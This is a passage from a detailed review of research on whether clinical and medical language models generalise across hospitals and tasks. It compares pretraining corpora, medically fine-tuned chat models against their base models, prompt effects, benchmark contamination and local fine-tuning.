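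The 13,780 original sentences came from interviews, a Montreal chatbot's training material and conversations with its users. The external test set had 1,000 sentences from online forums and a Quebec community organisation. The organisation's messages were mostly in French, and the team had translated them.

| Model | Type | Parameters | Internal macro-F1 | External macro-F1 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
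| BERT-base | general | 110 million | 0.85 | 0.64 | 21 |
| BioBERT | biomedical | 110 million | 0.81 | 0.65 | 16 |
| Bio+Clinical BERT | clinical | 110 million | 0.83 | 0.63 | 20 |
| Flan-T5-small | general | 77 million | 0.76 | 0.56 | 20 |
| Flan-T5-base | general | 248 million | 0.83 | 0.68 | 15 |
| Clinical-T5-base | clinical | 248 million | 0.77 | 0.58 | 19 |
| Flan-T5-large | general | 760 million | 0.83 | 0.68 | 15 |
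| Clinical-T5-large | clinical | 760 million | 0.72 | 0.55 | 17 |
| Flan-T5-xl | general | 3 billion | 0.83 | 0.71 | 12 |

T5 models take in text and produce text, and Flan-T5 is a version trained further on many labelled tasks. Flan-T5 beat Clinical-T5 on the external test at both sizes, but most of its lead was already present on the internal test, so its gap was only 2 to 4 points smaller. The order reversed among the encoders, and the general BERT-base had the largest gap of all.

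Ma and colleagues suggest that the clinical models did worse because patients write informally and about their daily lives, which hospital notes and journal articles don't prepare a model for. That would explain the low scores on both the internal and external test sets. It supports pretraining on text that resembles the task, but such a corpus need not be varied.

The paper reports p-values below 0.001 even for differences of one point, apparently because it treated 300 resampled scores per model as independent measurements. The confidence intervals are more informative. They extend about three points either side of each external score, so these data can't establish a difference of 2 to 4 points between two gaps.

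The next table shows the reduction in the gap for all three studies, calculated with the formula. Each lead is the score of the model with the presumably broader corpus minus the other model's score, in points.

| Comparison | Internal lead | External lead | Reduction in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas to i2b2, entities: LLaMA-3-70B over Bio+Clinical BERT | 1.1 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Texas to i2b2, relations: LLaMA-3-70B over BiomedBERT | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
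| Japanese case reports to progress notes: LLaMA-3.1-8B over BERT | 4.7 | 10.0 | 5.3 |
| Japanese progress notes to case reports: LLaMA-3.1-8B over BERT | 2.2 | 11.7 | 9.5 |
| HIV messages: Flan-T5-base over Clinical-T5-base | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| HIV messages: Flan-T5-large over Clinical-T5-large | 11 | 13 | 2 |
| HIV messages: BERT-base over Bio+Clinical BERT | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| HIV messages: BERT-base over BioBERT | 4 | −1 | −5 |

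The three largest reductions all come from comparing a small encoder with a generative model many times its size. Where the sizes match, the reductions range from −5 to 4 points. (The paper on HIV messages also lists Flan-T5-base's external lead as 8 points, not the 10 that its scores imply, which would halve that reduction.)

The Flan-T5 models share a pretraining corpus, so they give an idea of how much size could contribute. Their gap shrank from 20 points to 12 as they grew from 77 million to 3 billion parameters. That reduction is larger than the 6.3-point difference between Bio+Clinical BERT and LLaMA-3-70B. Flan-T5-small and BERT-base, which are both small but were pretrained on different corpora, had almost the same gap. Size may not have as much effect on hospital notes, and the two largest Flan-T5 models were also fine-tuned by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. Still,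 size and training method could be enough to explain the Texas and Japanese results.

### Clinical and general T5 on hospital notes

In *Are Clinical T5 Models Better for Clinical Text?*, Li, Harrigian and colleagues (2024) also held model size constant, at about 770 million parameters, but used hospital notes. One of their clinical models, MIMIC-T5, was pretrained only on MIMIC. The other, SciFive+MIMIC-T5, started as a general T5 and was further pretrained on biomedical papers and then on MIMIC-III. The table compares them with a T5 pretrained only on web text and with Flan-T5.

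| Test set | Source of the text | Web-only T5 | Flan-T5 | MIMIC-T5 | SciFive+MIMIC-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedNLI, accuracy | MIMIC-III | 0.859 | 0.860 | 0.868 | 0.856 |
| RadQA, F1 | MIMIC-III | 0.689 | 0.706 | 0.734 | 0.704 |
| CLIP, macro-F1 | MIMIC-III | 0.639 | 0.643 | 0.661 | 0.635 |
| HOC, F1 | Research articles | 0.849 | 0.848 | 0.828 | 0.851 |
| BC5CDR diseases, F1 | Research articles | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.812 | 0.836 |
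| NCBI-disease, F1 | Research articles | 0.851 | 0.844 | 0.791 | 0.854 |

MIMIC-T5 did best on notes from its own pretraining hospital and worst on research articles. SciFive+MIMIC-T5 did well on the articles, but on the MIMIC tasks it was no better than the general models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned and tested each model within one dataset, so all six rows are internal tests. The results show an advantage for text that resembles the pretraining corpus.

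This advantage also affects how to interpret an earlier result. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023), which introduced MIMIC-T5, reported that specialised clinical models can beat larger general ones. Li and colleagues confirmed that MIMIC-T5 beats a general T5 of the same size on the three clinical tasks above, but all three use notes from its pretraining corpus.

They then used notes from a different hospital system, covering internal medicine, emergency medicine, paediatrics, obstetrics and gynaecology, and surgery. The task was to detect stigmatising language about patients. The clinical T5 models did worse than the general ones, and Li and colleagues conclude that the clinical models are overfitted to the few clinical datasets available.

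This comparison supports the hypothesis better than any other between general and clinical models, because the models match in architecture and size and the notes come from a hospital that supplied no pretraining text. But the general corpus was larger as well as more varied. MIMIC-T5 was trained on about 2 billion tokens, repeated roughly 19 times, while T5's web corpus, C4, has about 150 billion. The task may also favour pretraining on web text, because words that carry a judgement about a patient, such as "pleasant" or "unwilling", are everyday words. Results on drug dosages or abbreviations might have been different.

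### Pretraining at one hospital and fine-tuning at another

To separate variety from quantity, researchers have to pretrain on equal amounts of text. Bear Don't Walk, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Clinically relevant pretraining is all you need*, did this with three sets of notes, each of about 255 million tokens:

- intensive care notes from MIMIC
- intensive care notes from Columbia University's medical centre in New York
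- notes from all departments at Columbia

They started each time from the same encoder, already pretrained on biomedical papers, and trained it for ten passes on one of the three sets. They then fine-tuned and tested all three encoders on two tasks at each hospital: assigning the 50 most common diagnosis codes and identifying social factors such as smoking and housing.

The three encoders performed about equally well on every task at both hospitals. The encoder pretrained in Boston did as well at Columbia, in New York, as one pretrained there. The encoder pretrained on notes from all departments had no general advantage, although those notes were more varied than the intensive care notes and came from more than three times as many Columbia patients. On diagnosis codes, it did slightly better than the Columbia intensive care encoder at Columbia, where the test notes came from all departments,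 and slightly worse on MIMIC, where they came from intensive care. These small differences suggest that pretraining on notes from the same setting as the test notes helps more than pretraining on varied notes.

This is the best-controlled evidence on hospital notes, and it counts against the idea that pretraining on one hospital's notes ties an encoder to that hospital. But it doesn't measure the generalisation gap, because the team always fine-tuned on labelled notes from the hospital where it tested, and those labels may correct whatever weakness the pretraining left. The team also says that a hospital may not need its own pretraining, but probably still needs to adapt a model that someone else fine-tuned for a task.

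All three encoders shared an earlier, much larger round of pretraining on papers, which could have hidden the effects of the smaller second round. The social-factor task in MIMIC also had only 91 training notes and 56 test notes, too few to reveal a modest difference.

A broader corpus didn't come with a smaller fall on the test data from Pakistan either. GatorTron was pretrained on Wikipedia, biomedical papers and clinical notes, and its F1 on three entity types fell by 26 points, compared with 16 points for BioMegatron, which was pretrained on biomedical papers.

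### Twenty datasets, but mostly one hospital

Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *BioClinical ModernBERT*, wanted an encoder that didn't depend on MIMIC, so they trained one on 50.7 billion tokens of biomedical papers and abstracts, plus 20 clinical datasets from several countries. They expected the variety to help the model handle differences between institutions and between individual doctors' styles.

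The clinical part is much less varied than the number of datasets suggests. Sounack and colleagues acknowledge that MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV supply over 95% of it, and the share is nearer 98% by their token counts. Most of the rest is a single collection of American chest X-ray reports. The other 17 datasets together make up about 0.3%.

BioClinical ModernBERT beat earlier clinical and biomedical encoders on four of five tasks, but the team fine-tuned and tested within each dataset, so there is no external score. Only one of the five tasks, on changes described in chest X-ray reports, uses notes from a hospital that isn't in the pretraining corpus. On that task the base model's F1 was 0.951, compared with 0.950 for Bio+Clinical BERT and 0.952 for Clinical-Longformer, whose clinical pretraining text came entirely from MIMIC-III. Every encoder scored 0.94 or 0.95, which leaves little room to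 detect a benefit from a more varied corpus.

The largest improvement was in identifying which of 13 conditions a patient has, where Bio+Clinical BERT scored 0.26 and the new base model scored 0.58. But the notes for this task come from MIMIC-III, and many are longer than the 512 tokens that older encoders can process at once. ModernBERT, the general encoder on which the new model builds, accepts 8,192 tokens and scored 0.48 without any medical pretraining.

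Finding patients' names and other identifying details in clinical text allows a more specific check of the mechanism. MIMIC replaces these details with placeholders, so pretraining on it gives an encoder no examples of real names in clinical sentences. *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (2019), which introduced Bio+Clinical BERT, reported better results than general models except on this task. Some of the 20 datasets contain realistic invented names instead of placeholders, and Sounack and colleagues credit these names for their model's F1 of 0.83 on the task, against 0.74 for Bio+Clinical BERT.

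Two of their other results weaken that explanation. BioBERT, which was pretrained on biomedical papers that contain no such placeholders, also scored only 0.74. Clinical-Longformer scored 0.82 despite its pretraining on MIMIC-III.

### Filtered and rewritten web text

The French study by Huang and colleagues gives the most detailed evidence on what a good medical corpus contains. For each corpus, they pretrained an encoder of the same design from scratch on 20 billion tokens, then fine-tuned and tested it on seven French medical tasks. The scores in the table are scaled on each task so that the worst corpus gets 0 and the best gets 100, then averaged over the tasks. A difference of 30 may therefore correspond to a small difference in F1.

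| Pretraining corpus | Scaled score (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| PubMed abstracts translated into French | 38 ± 15 |
| NACHOS, a curated French medical corpus | 46 ± 14 |
| Medical web pages, unfiltered | 45 ± 15 |
| Web pages on biomedical and clinical topics only | 64 ± 13 |
| Web pages with at least 10% medical terms | 78 ± 6 |
| Web pages with at least 20% medical terms | 71 ± 12 |
| Web pages with at least 10% medical terms and high educational quality | 81 ± 4 |

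Pretraining on the unfiltered web pages was no better than pretraining on the curated corpus, although the pages cover a wider range of styles and sources. The improvement came from keeping only pages where medical terms made up at least a tenth of the characters, so the encoder trained on more medical vocabulary for the same amount of computing. The filtered pages probably still vary more than a curated corpus does, but judging by this experiment, the improvement came from the density of medical terms.

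A second experiment deliberately varied the style. A language model rewrote 100,000 web documents for different genres and audiences, for example turning an encyclopaedia entry on a drug into a pharmacist's reference. An existing rewriting method, which varies genre and audience without aiming at medical vocabulary, produced a worse corpus than the original documents. It scored 28 and the originals scored 50 on a scale specific to this experiment. The team's own method scored 98 with the same rewriting model. It also varies the register and the use of abbreviations, but it removes non-medical filler and keeps the medical facts as well.

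Adding more styles alone evidently didn't help here. It might help once the text is dense enough in medical terms, but the team's method changes the range of styles and the density of terms at the same time. The method's results also depended heavily on which model did the rewriting, and with GPT-OSS-120B the score was 2.

Like BioClinical ModernBERT, the encoders were tested only on held-out examples from the datasets used to fine-tune them. Huang and colleagues identified corpora that raise internal scores, but it is unknown whether the same corpora narrow the gap between internal and external scores.

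### What a direct test would need

None of these studies varies only the diversity of the pretraining corpus and then tests the fine-tuned model at a hospital that supplied no labels. A team could do this by building two equal-sized corpora, as Bear Don't Walk and colleagues did, but with notes from one hospital in the first and from ten hospitals in the second. They could then fine-tune both encoders on labelled notes from one hospital and test them at that hospital and at another. The external hospital would have to be absent from both corpora, so MIMIC and much of i2b2 could not serve as the external test set if either corpus included notes from Beth Israel Deaconess.

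The test sets would need to be larger than usual, because the reduction in the gap is a difference between two differences. Suppose the encoder with the varied corpus leads by 1 point of accuracy on internal cases and 5 on external ones, and that only one of the two encoders is right on 8% of the internal cases and 15% of the external ones. With 500 cases at each hospital, the 95% interval for the 4-point reduction would run from about 0 to 8. An interval of 2 points either side would need about 2,200 cases at each. The team would also need to repeat the pretraining with several random seeds.

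The main obstacle to the experiment is getting access to notes from ten hospitals. General models don't need this access because they are trained on public text, and Jia and colleagues note that they can match medically adapted chat models on standard benchmarks. But using web text instead of hospital notes can't replace the experiment, because it changes the type of text as well as its variety.

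## Do medically fine-tuned chat models keep their advantage on unseen medical tasks?

Some developers build medical chat models by further training a general model, such as Llama or Mistral, on medical papers, guidelines, exam questions or conversations. They hope this will improve its answers to any medical request, instead of its performance on a single task. OpenBioLLM, Med42, Meditron and Google's MedGemma are examples. Their developers usually cite scores on exam questions as evidence of quality, but hospitals want models for other work, such as coding discharge summaries.

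### Why exam scores are internal scores

The usual benchmarks are MedQA, MedMCQA, the medical part of MMLU and PubMedQA, which asks for a yes, no or maybe answer to a research question about an abstract. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) lists the training data for ten medical models. The data for the three Med42 models included these question sets, and Clinical Camel's included 4,000 MedQA questions. MedQA's 1,273 test questions are therefore an internal test set for Med42.

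Other models are harder to classify. According to the model card for *OpenBioLLM-8B*, Saama AI Labs used a "custom" medical instruction dataset, a description that doesn't rule out any type of task. Meditron's additional training text consisted of guidelines and research articles, but its developers knew which benchmarks people would judge it by. *Towards Evaluating and Building Versatile Large Language Models for Medicine* (2024) suggests that developers may have optimised various models for multiple-choice questions because so much research uses them. Picking the version of a model with the best MedQA score would inflate that score, even without MedQA training data.

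Researchers measure what medical training added by subtracting the original model's score from the medical model's score on the same task. If the training improved the model's grasp of medicine in general, the medical model should also outscore the original on clinical tasks.

### Journal cases and clinical documents

Dorfner and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of biomedical fine-tuning for large language models*, chose tests that were unlikely to be in the medical models' training data. They used case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, and clinical tasks such as extracting information, summarising documents and assigning diagnosis codes. The medical models usually did worse than general-purpose ones, especially on tasks that didn't mainly test medical knowledge, and they hallucinated more often.

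On the *NEJM* cases, OpenBioLLM-8B scored 30%, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 64.3%. The larger versions scored nearly the same on the *JAMA* cases, with 66.4% for OpenBioLLM-70B and 65% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

The 34-point difference between the smaller models doesn't measure the effect of medical training, because they had different starting points. According to its model card, OpenBioLLM-8B was built on plain Llama-3-8B, which lacks the general instruction training that Meta gave the Instruct version. OpenBioLLM-70B did start from the Instruct version, according to Jeong and colleagues, and the two larger models scored almost the same. Dorfner and colleagues present this as a contrast between small and large models, but the starting points could also explain it.

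*Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?* (Dada, Koraş and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 medical models with their general counterparts on six tasks. Three have short inputs: MedNLI, summarising patients' questions, and listing a patient's problems from part of a note. The other three have long ones: answering questions about long fictional records (LongHealth), answering patients' questions from discharge summaries, and assigning diagnosis codes to discharge summaries. The table shows each medical model's advantage in points. The exam column averages the differences reported in earlier evaluations on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA.

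| Medical model | General model family | Exams | Short clinical tasks | Long clinical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B | Llama 2 | +6.1 | −7.1 | not tested |
| Meditron-70B | Llama 2 | +3.6 | −4.6 | not tested |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral 0.1 | +4.1 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| BioMistral-7B-DARE | Mistral 0.1 | +4.6 | +2.9 | +2.7 |
| Internist.ai 7B | Mistral 0.1 | not given | −2.1 | +5.5 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama 3 | −0.6 | −15.2 | −13.5 |
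| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama 3 | +1.5 | −4.8 | −10.5 |
| Med42-8B | Llama 3 | +0.5 | +2.5 | −1.4 |
| Med42-70B | Llama 3 | +2.8 | −7.6 | −15.1 |
| Aloe-8B-Alpha | Llama 3 | +2.2 | −5.9 | −8.7 |
| Meditron3-8B | Llama 3.1 | not given | −2.8 | −15.0 |
| Meditron3-70B | Llama 3.1 | not given | −2.2 | −8.5 |

Eight of the nine models with exam results improved on exams. Only three of those eight also improved on the short clinical tasks, and only the two BioMistral models improved on the long ones.

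The paper's main result, that 11 of the 12 models declined, is weaker than it sounds because it counts any model whose score fell on at least one task. If medical training made no difference and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, a model tested on six tasks would have only a 1 in 64 chance of avoiding a fall. On average, between 11 and 12 of these models would then score lower on at least one task.

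Other results in the same paper are much harder to attribute to chance. Four of the ten models tested on all six tasks did worse on every one. If each result were a coin toss, the expected number of such models would be 0.16. Of the 66 comparisons, 46 were losses, and four models lost at least 20 points on LongHealth. The paper includes no significance tests, but a 20-point fall on LongHealth's 400 questions is far too large to be sampling error.

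The two studies aren't fully independent, since Dorfner and colleagues also used this set of tasks, called CLUE. Both studies also have the problem with OpenBioLLM-8B's starting point.

### Lost knowledge or lost obedience?

Medical training could make a model worse at clinical tasks by weakening general skills, such as following instructions and reading long texts, an effect machine learning researchers call forgetting. Dada and colleagues found several signs of it. Part of LongHealth asks about information that isn't in the record, so the correct response is that there is no answer. All seven medical models in the Llama 3 and 3.1 families scored 13 to 79 points lower on this part than their general counterparts. They also produced fewer valid diagnosis codes, and some counted upwards from one code to the next. Other outputs repeated the same words endlessly.

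These errors don't show whether the models had lost medical knowledge or only the habit of answering as instructed. Jeong and colleagues help separate the two by comparing each of the ten medical models with the exact model it was built from, on exam questions and on questions about clinical notes. For each model and dataset, they tried up to 11 prompt formats and, where the prompt included worked examples, ten sets of examples. They kept whichever prompt worked best on a separate validation set.

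They then used constrained decoding, which lets a model output only one of the permitted option letters, so it can't lose points for rambling or using the wrong format. In a further experiment, they fine-tuned both models in each pair on the dataset's own training questions. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the medical model did significantly better than its original, about the same, or significantly worse.

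| How the models answered | Exam questions: better / same / worse | Clinical notes: better / same / worse |
|---|---|---|
| No examples, free text | 9 / 56 / 35 | 28 / 36 / 36 |
| No examples, option letters only | 17 / 69 / 15 | 35 / 37 / 28 |
| Three examples, free text | 12 / 49 / 38 | 27 / 17 / 57 |
| Three examples, option letters only | 11 / 74 / 15 | 33 / 23 / 43 |
| After fine-tuning on the dataset | 54 / 46 / 0 | 7 / 91 / 3 |

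On exam questions, more than half of the losses disappeared when the models could output only option letters. Many of the medical models evidently still had as much medical knowledge as the originals but had become worse at giving answers in the expected format. On clinical notes, the same restriction removed only about a quarter of the losses, so format accounted for a smaller share of them.

Fine-tuning on the dataset removed nearly all the losses on both kinds of question, so a task's own training examples could usually restore the performance lost through medical training. However, those scores are internal and don't show whether the recovery would hold at another hospital.

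An earlier study also found losses that format can't explain. In *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings*, Ceballos Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues (2024) had 12 medical professionals write instructions for 16 tasks on hospital notes. They tested three clinical models from the Llama 2 era alongside their general counterparts. In the classification tasks, they read each answer from the model's probabilities for the permitted labels, so a badly formatted reply couldn't lower a model's score. Two of the three general models still did better on average than their clinical counterparts, and the exception, Alpaca, did poorly on everything.

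Unfamiliar text doesn't fully explain the results either. In *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025), models had to check whether research articles reported the required details of a trial. BioMistral, Meditron and OpenBioLLM did worse than their general-purpose equivalents, although research articles make up much of the medical text used to train such models. Most checks only required finding information in the article, which is a general skill.

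BioMistral-7B-DARE, which merges the parameters of BioMistral-7B with those of the general model, is perhaps the most direct evidence of forgetting. It was the only medical model to beat its counterpart on all six CLUE tasks. Merging should help if the medical training had overwritten something useful. But this is a single case, and the merged model led ordinary BioMistral by only 2 to 3 points on average.

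Further pretraining on biomedical text doesn't always make a model forget. In *BioMamba*, published in October 2026, it improved predictions of biomedical text and left predictions of ordinary web text about as good as before. The study also found little loss on six multiple-choice tests outside medicine. But a model can keep predicting text well while getting worse at following instructions, so these results don't rule out the kind of damage found on LongHealth.

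### Fitting to multiple choice

A medical model may also learn exam techniques, such as eliminating implausible options, which doesn't help it write a summary. Researchers can test for this by asking the same questions without the options.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested 12 models on 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, a newer set of exam-style cases. Another language model judged whether each free-text answer matched the official one. An expert checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 49.

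Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. Some of this fall involves no special exam skill. Guessing could account for about 12 of the 31 points, because a model that knew 50.9% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score 0.509 + 0.491/4 = 0.63. The options also make clear which of several reasonable answers the examiner had in mind.

The two medical models lost the most when the answer options were removed, 40.0 points for MedGemma 4B and 37.6 for MedGemma 27B. With options, MedGemma 27B scored about 86%, slightly more than the general models Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. Without them, it scored the lowest of the three, at about 49%, while the other two scored roughly 54% and 57%, judging by the paper's figures for cost per correct answer.

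Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that medically trained models rely more on the answer options. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't establish it because they didn't test Gemma 3, the general model behind MedGemma. The largest loss among the general models was 36.8 points, less than one point below MedGemma 27B's. Small models also lost more than large ones from the same provider, and both MedGemma models are fairly small. On MedBullets alone, MedGemma 4B's loss of 28.4 points was close to the average. Testing Gemma 3 on the same questions, with and without options, would show whether the medical training was responsible.

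Training on exam questions could also teach a model never to decline to answer, since one of the options is always right. This would fit Med42-70B's 79-point drop on the LongHealth questions that have no answer. But Med42-8B, trained on the same kinds of exam data, dropped by only 13 points.

Fitting to the multiple-choice format can't explain all the losses on clinical tasks. In the experiments by Jeong and colleagues, every question about clinical notes had a fixed set of answers, and the medical models still lost more often than they won when they answered in free text. Exam sets also differ in ways unrelated to the number of options, as the earlier experiment with probes trained on MedQA and tested on MedMCQA showed.

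### Have the models seen the test questions?

Leakage within a dataset can inflate a held-out score, and with public benchmarks, the test questions themselves may also be in the training data. Websites copy exam questions freely, so the questions may appear in a general model's pretraining data and again in a medical model's fine-tuning data.

Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for signs of this by giving each model only the answer options and prompting it to reconstruct the question. The best general model reconstructed 26.8% of the questions, and the two MedGemma models reconstructed 17.9% and 15.5%. By this measure, there was no more evidence of prior exposure to the questions in the medical models than in general models.

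On average, models were 7.4 points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct than on the others, and this gap was 14.5 points when they had to answer without options. But for every model, the largest group of questions was those it answered correctly but couldn't reconstruct, so memorised questions probably don't account for most of the score.

The probe can produce both false positives and false negatives. A strong model may reconstruct an unseen question from four distinctive drug names, and a model may have memorised which diagnosis goes with a case without being able to reproduce the case. Easier questions may also be easier both to answer and to reconstruct.

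Overlap with the test questions would explain inflated exam gains, but not why a medical model would do worse than its original on discharge summaries. Jeong and colleagues also excluded medical models from comparisons on any exam set that they knew the developers had used for training. The remaining models still beat their originals in only 9% of comparisons on exam questions asked without worked examples.

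### General models that already know the material

Medical training adds less if the general model has already learned most of the material. Jeong and colleagues point out that almost all the medical models they tested relied mainly on PubMed articles, and that the open datasets used to pretrain general models often include PubMed.

The CLUE results fit this explanation. Medical models related to Mistral 0.1, a fairly weak general model from 2023, improved in 12 of 18 comparisons. Those related to the stronger Llama 3 and 3.1 improved in only 5 of 42. Mistral 0.2, the next general version, beat BioMistral-7B-DARE on all six tasks, so switching to the newer general model would have helped more than this medical training did.

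What the general model already knew before fine-tuning can explain why a gain disappears, but not why a score falls. Forgetting is the better-supported explanation for lower scores. Both probably contribute, because a strong general model has less to learn from medical papers and more skill to lose. Newer medical models also tend to use different training data and methods from older ones, so comparing model families doesn't isolate the effect of the starting model's quality.

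### Did the prompts put medical models at a disadvantage?

Defenders of medical models can object that evaluators used the wrong prompts. According to OpenBioLLM-8B's model card, performance will suffer unless users follow the exact Llama 3 Instruct chat format. Dada and colleagues used each instruction-tuned model's published template but didn't tune the prompts or try other settings, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

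Jeong and colleagues found that the choice of prompt strongly affects these comparisons, mostly by exaggerating the medical models' advantage. When they tuned the prompt for the medical model alone, used the same prompt for the original and ignored statistical uncertainty, medical models won 74.2% of the comparisons on exam questions asked without worked examples. When they tuned a prompt for each model and tested for statistical significance, medical models won 9.0%. Many of the published advantages may have come from comparisons of the first kind. Developers had not reported a significance test for any of the seven families of medical language models examined, and the developers of three hadn't compared their model with its original at all.

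Better prompts didn't give OpenBioLLM-8B an advantage either. Without examples in the prompt, it did significantly worse than plain Llama-3-8B, the model it was actually fine-tuned from, on 54% of the exam datasets and better on none. With three examples, it did significantly worse on 31% and better on 8%. Its medical training therefore brought little benefit even in a fair comparison, although the 34-point difference on the NEJM cases exaggerates the harm.

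Clinicians don't usually tune prompts on a validation set, so performance with ordinary instructions also matters. In the study by Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, switching between two instructions for the same classification task could change a model's AUC by as much as 0.6. Clinical Camel could beat its general counterpart at extraction with the best instruction, but it did much worse with the worst one. Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues describe clinical models in general as especially brittle, but this fits Clinical Camel better than Asclepius, another of the three clinical models, whose extraction scores varied the least.

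### Where medical training helps

The clearest benefit comes after further fine-tuning on a particular exam dataset. In experiments by Jeong and colleagues, medical models then beat their base models in 54% of comparisons and never did significantly worse. The average gain was only 1.6 points, and it didn't extend to clinical notes, where 91% of comparisons were ties.

Some of the apparent benefit of medical fine-tuning comes from learning to converse. Clinical Camel and the first Med42 were built on Llama-2-70B, which has no instruction training, and their training data included conversations. Without examples in the prompt, they did significantly better than Llama-2-70B on 88% and 75% of the clinical-note datasets, respectively. Three examples are usually enough to show a model without instruction training what kind of answer to give. With three examples in the prompt, Clinical Camel did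 no better than Llama-2-70B on any of the three datasets short enough to test, and did worse on two. Med42 still did better on two of them, so its advantage didn't come only from knowing the answer format.

*Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* reports a larger success for a medical model with 8 billion parameters. When expert reviewers compared how it and GPT-4o extracted clinical information, they preferred the medical model's factual accuracy in 35% of cases and GPT-4o's in 24%. If the result holds up, a hospital could get better answers from a small model on its own computers than from a much larger service. But the medical model's developers ran the test themselves. They also compared it with GPT-4o rather than the model they started from, so the results don't show how much the medical training contributed.

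MedGemma, which Google released in 2025, has done better than most earlier medical models in tests its makers didn't choose. In *HIVMedQA* (2025), a set of questions about managing HIV, it often ranked second, while the other medical models didn't outperform general ones. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tests critical appraisal, which means judging a research article's methods and conclusions. MedGemma and Gemma 3 scored similarly on it when given the full article. Google seems to have avoided the severe losses of the Llama 3 models, but the medical training brought no clear advantage in critical appraisal.

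### What do commercial clinical products show?

Doctors increasingly use commercial assistants built for clinical questions. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared two of them, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 1,000 test items came from MedQA and HealthBench, which assesses whether answers to health questions meet clinicians' expectations. The general models consistently did better, and GPT-5 did best. The clinical assistants gave less complete answers, took less account of context and communicated less well.

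This is useful to someone choosing a product, but it is weak evidence about medical fine-tuning. Outsiders don't know which language model runs inside a closed product, or whether the company fine-tuned it. The product may instead search a medical library and pass the results to a general model with instructions to answer briefly and cite sources. A low score could then come from an older or smaller model, a poor search or a deliberately short answer.

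The test also favours the general models in some respects. MedQA is public, so the general models may have seen its questions, and OpenAI, which makes GPT-5, also created HealthBench. A product designed to find and cite current guidelines gets little credit for doing so on an exam question with a fixed answer. To measure what fine-tuning contributed, the company would need to run the product with its own model and with the general model it was fine-tuned from, keeping the search system and instructions the same.

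## Which changes to fine-tuning reduce the fall?

Researchers have mainly tried three changes to fine-tuning. They fine-tune on labelled notes from the new hospital, train on several sources at once, or replace a single dataset with many tasks or with text that does not come from a hospital. Each change also tests possible explanations for the fall. For example, if training on varied notes closes the gap at a hospital that supplied none of those notes, the original model had probably learned too much of one hospital's style.

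### Local notes against more notes

Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, compared several ways of fine-tuning ClinicLLM, an encoder pretrained on notes from four New York hospitals in one health system. The model predicted from an admission note whether the patient would return within 30 days of discharge. The standard version used all 161,773 training notes, of which the two smallest hospitals supplied only 4,502 and 3,451.

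Every hospital supplied training notes, so only the period made the test external. At the smallest hospital, the AUC was 0.71 on a random split of notes up to June 2021, but 0.51 on notes about new patients from the next six months, which is little better than guessing. The team tried three remedies:

- training a separate model on each hospital's own notes
- training the two small hospitals' models on similar notes from the other hospitals as well, with similarity measured by embeddings
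- sorting all the notes into four clusters of similar notes and training a model on each

The table shows the AUC on the later notes.

| Hospital | Own training notes | All notes | Own notes only | Similar notes added | By cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 0.746 | 0.740 | not tried | 0.700 |
| 2 | 51,545 | 0.730 | 0.732 | not tried | 0.665 |
| 3 | 4,502 | 0.699 | 0.716 | 0.679 | 0.703 |
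| 4 | 3,451 | 0.512 | 0.572 | 0.500 | 0.505 |

According to the abstract, local fine-tuning raised the AUC by 0.25% to 11.74%. These are relative increases, and they exclude Hospital 1, where the AUC fell slightly. In points, the gains were 0.2, 1.7 and 6.0. Even the largest gain, at Hospital 4, could be due to chance. If that hospital supplied the same share of the later notes as of the training notes, its test set had about 440 notes and 60 readmissions, and the margin of error on each AUC is about 8 points.

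Local fine-tuning also reduced the average difference between predicted and actual readmission rates, from 0.27 to 0.08 at Hospital 3 and from 0.42 to 0.22 at Hospital 4. Readmission rates differed by only about 5 percentage points between hospitals, so label shift can explain little of the original error.

The experiment with similar notes was a weak test of the idea because the similarity threshold was so loose that each training set had over 100,000 notes, about two-thirds of the full set. Training on similar notes raised the AUC on the random split by about 4 points at both small hospitals, so a team with only an internal test would have adopted it, but it lowered the AUC on the later notes.

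Unfamiliar wording probably doesn't explain the poor result at Hospital 4, because the pretrained encoder predicted masked words in the later notes about equally well at all four hospitals. Rahman and colleagues suggest that differences in specialisation and types of patient may matter instead.

ClinicLLM started from the parameters of NYUTron. In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) had tested NYUTron on discharge notes from two hospitals, one in Manhattan and one in Brooklyn. At both hospitals, fine-tuning on local notes worked better than fine-tuning on the other hospital's notes, regardless of which hospital supplied the pretraining text. Brooklyn's training data covered fewer than half as many patients as Manhattan's, so the local advantage there didn't come from having more data.

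### How many local labels are enough?

For extracting facts, a few hundred labelled texts may be enough. In Pakistan, 120 local notes brought the encoders' scores close to those they had reached on American notes. *Fine-Tuning LLMs on Small Medical Datasets* (2025), which didn't test transfer between hospitals, found that models fine-tuned on 200 examples classified texts better than much larger models that hadn't been fine-tuned. In entity recognition, scores seemed to level off at around 300 examples. The number of notes can understate the labelling work, though, because one note may contain dozens of names to mark.

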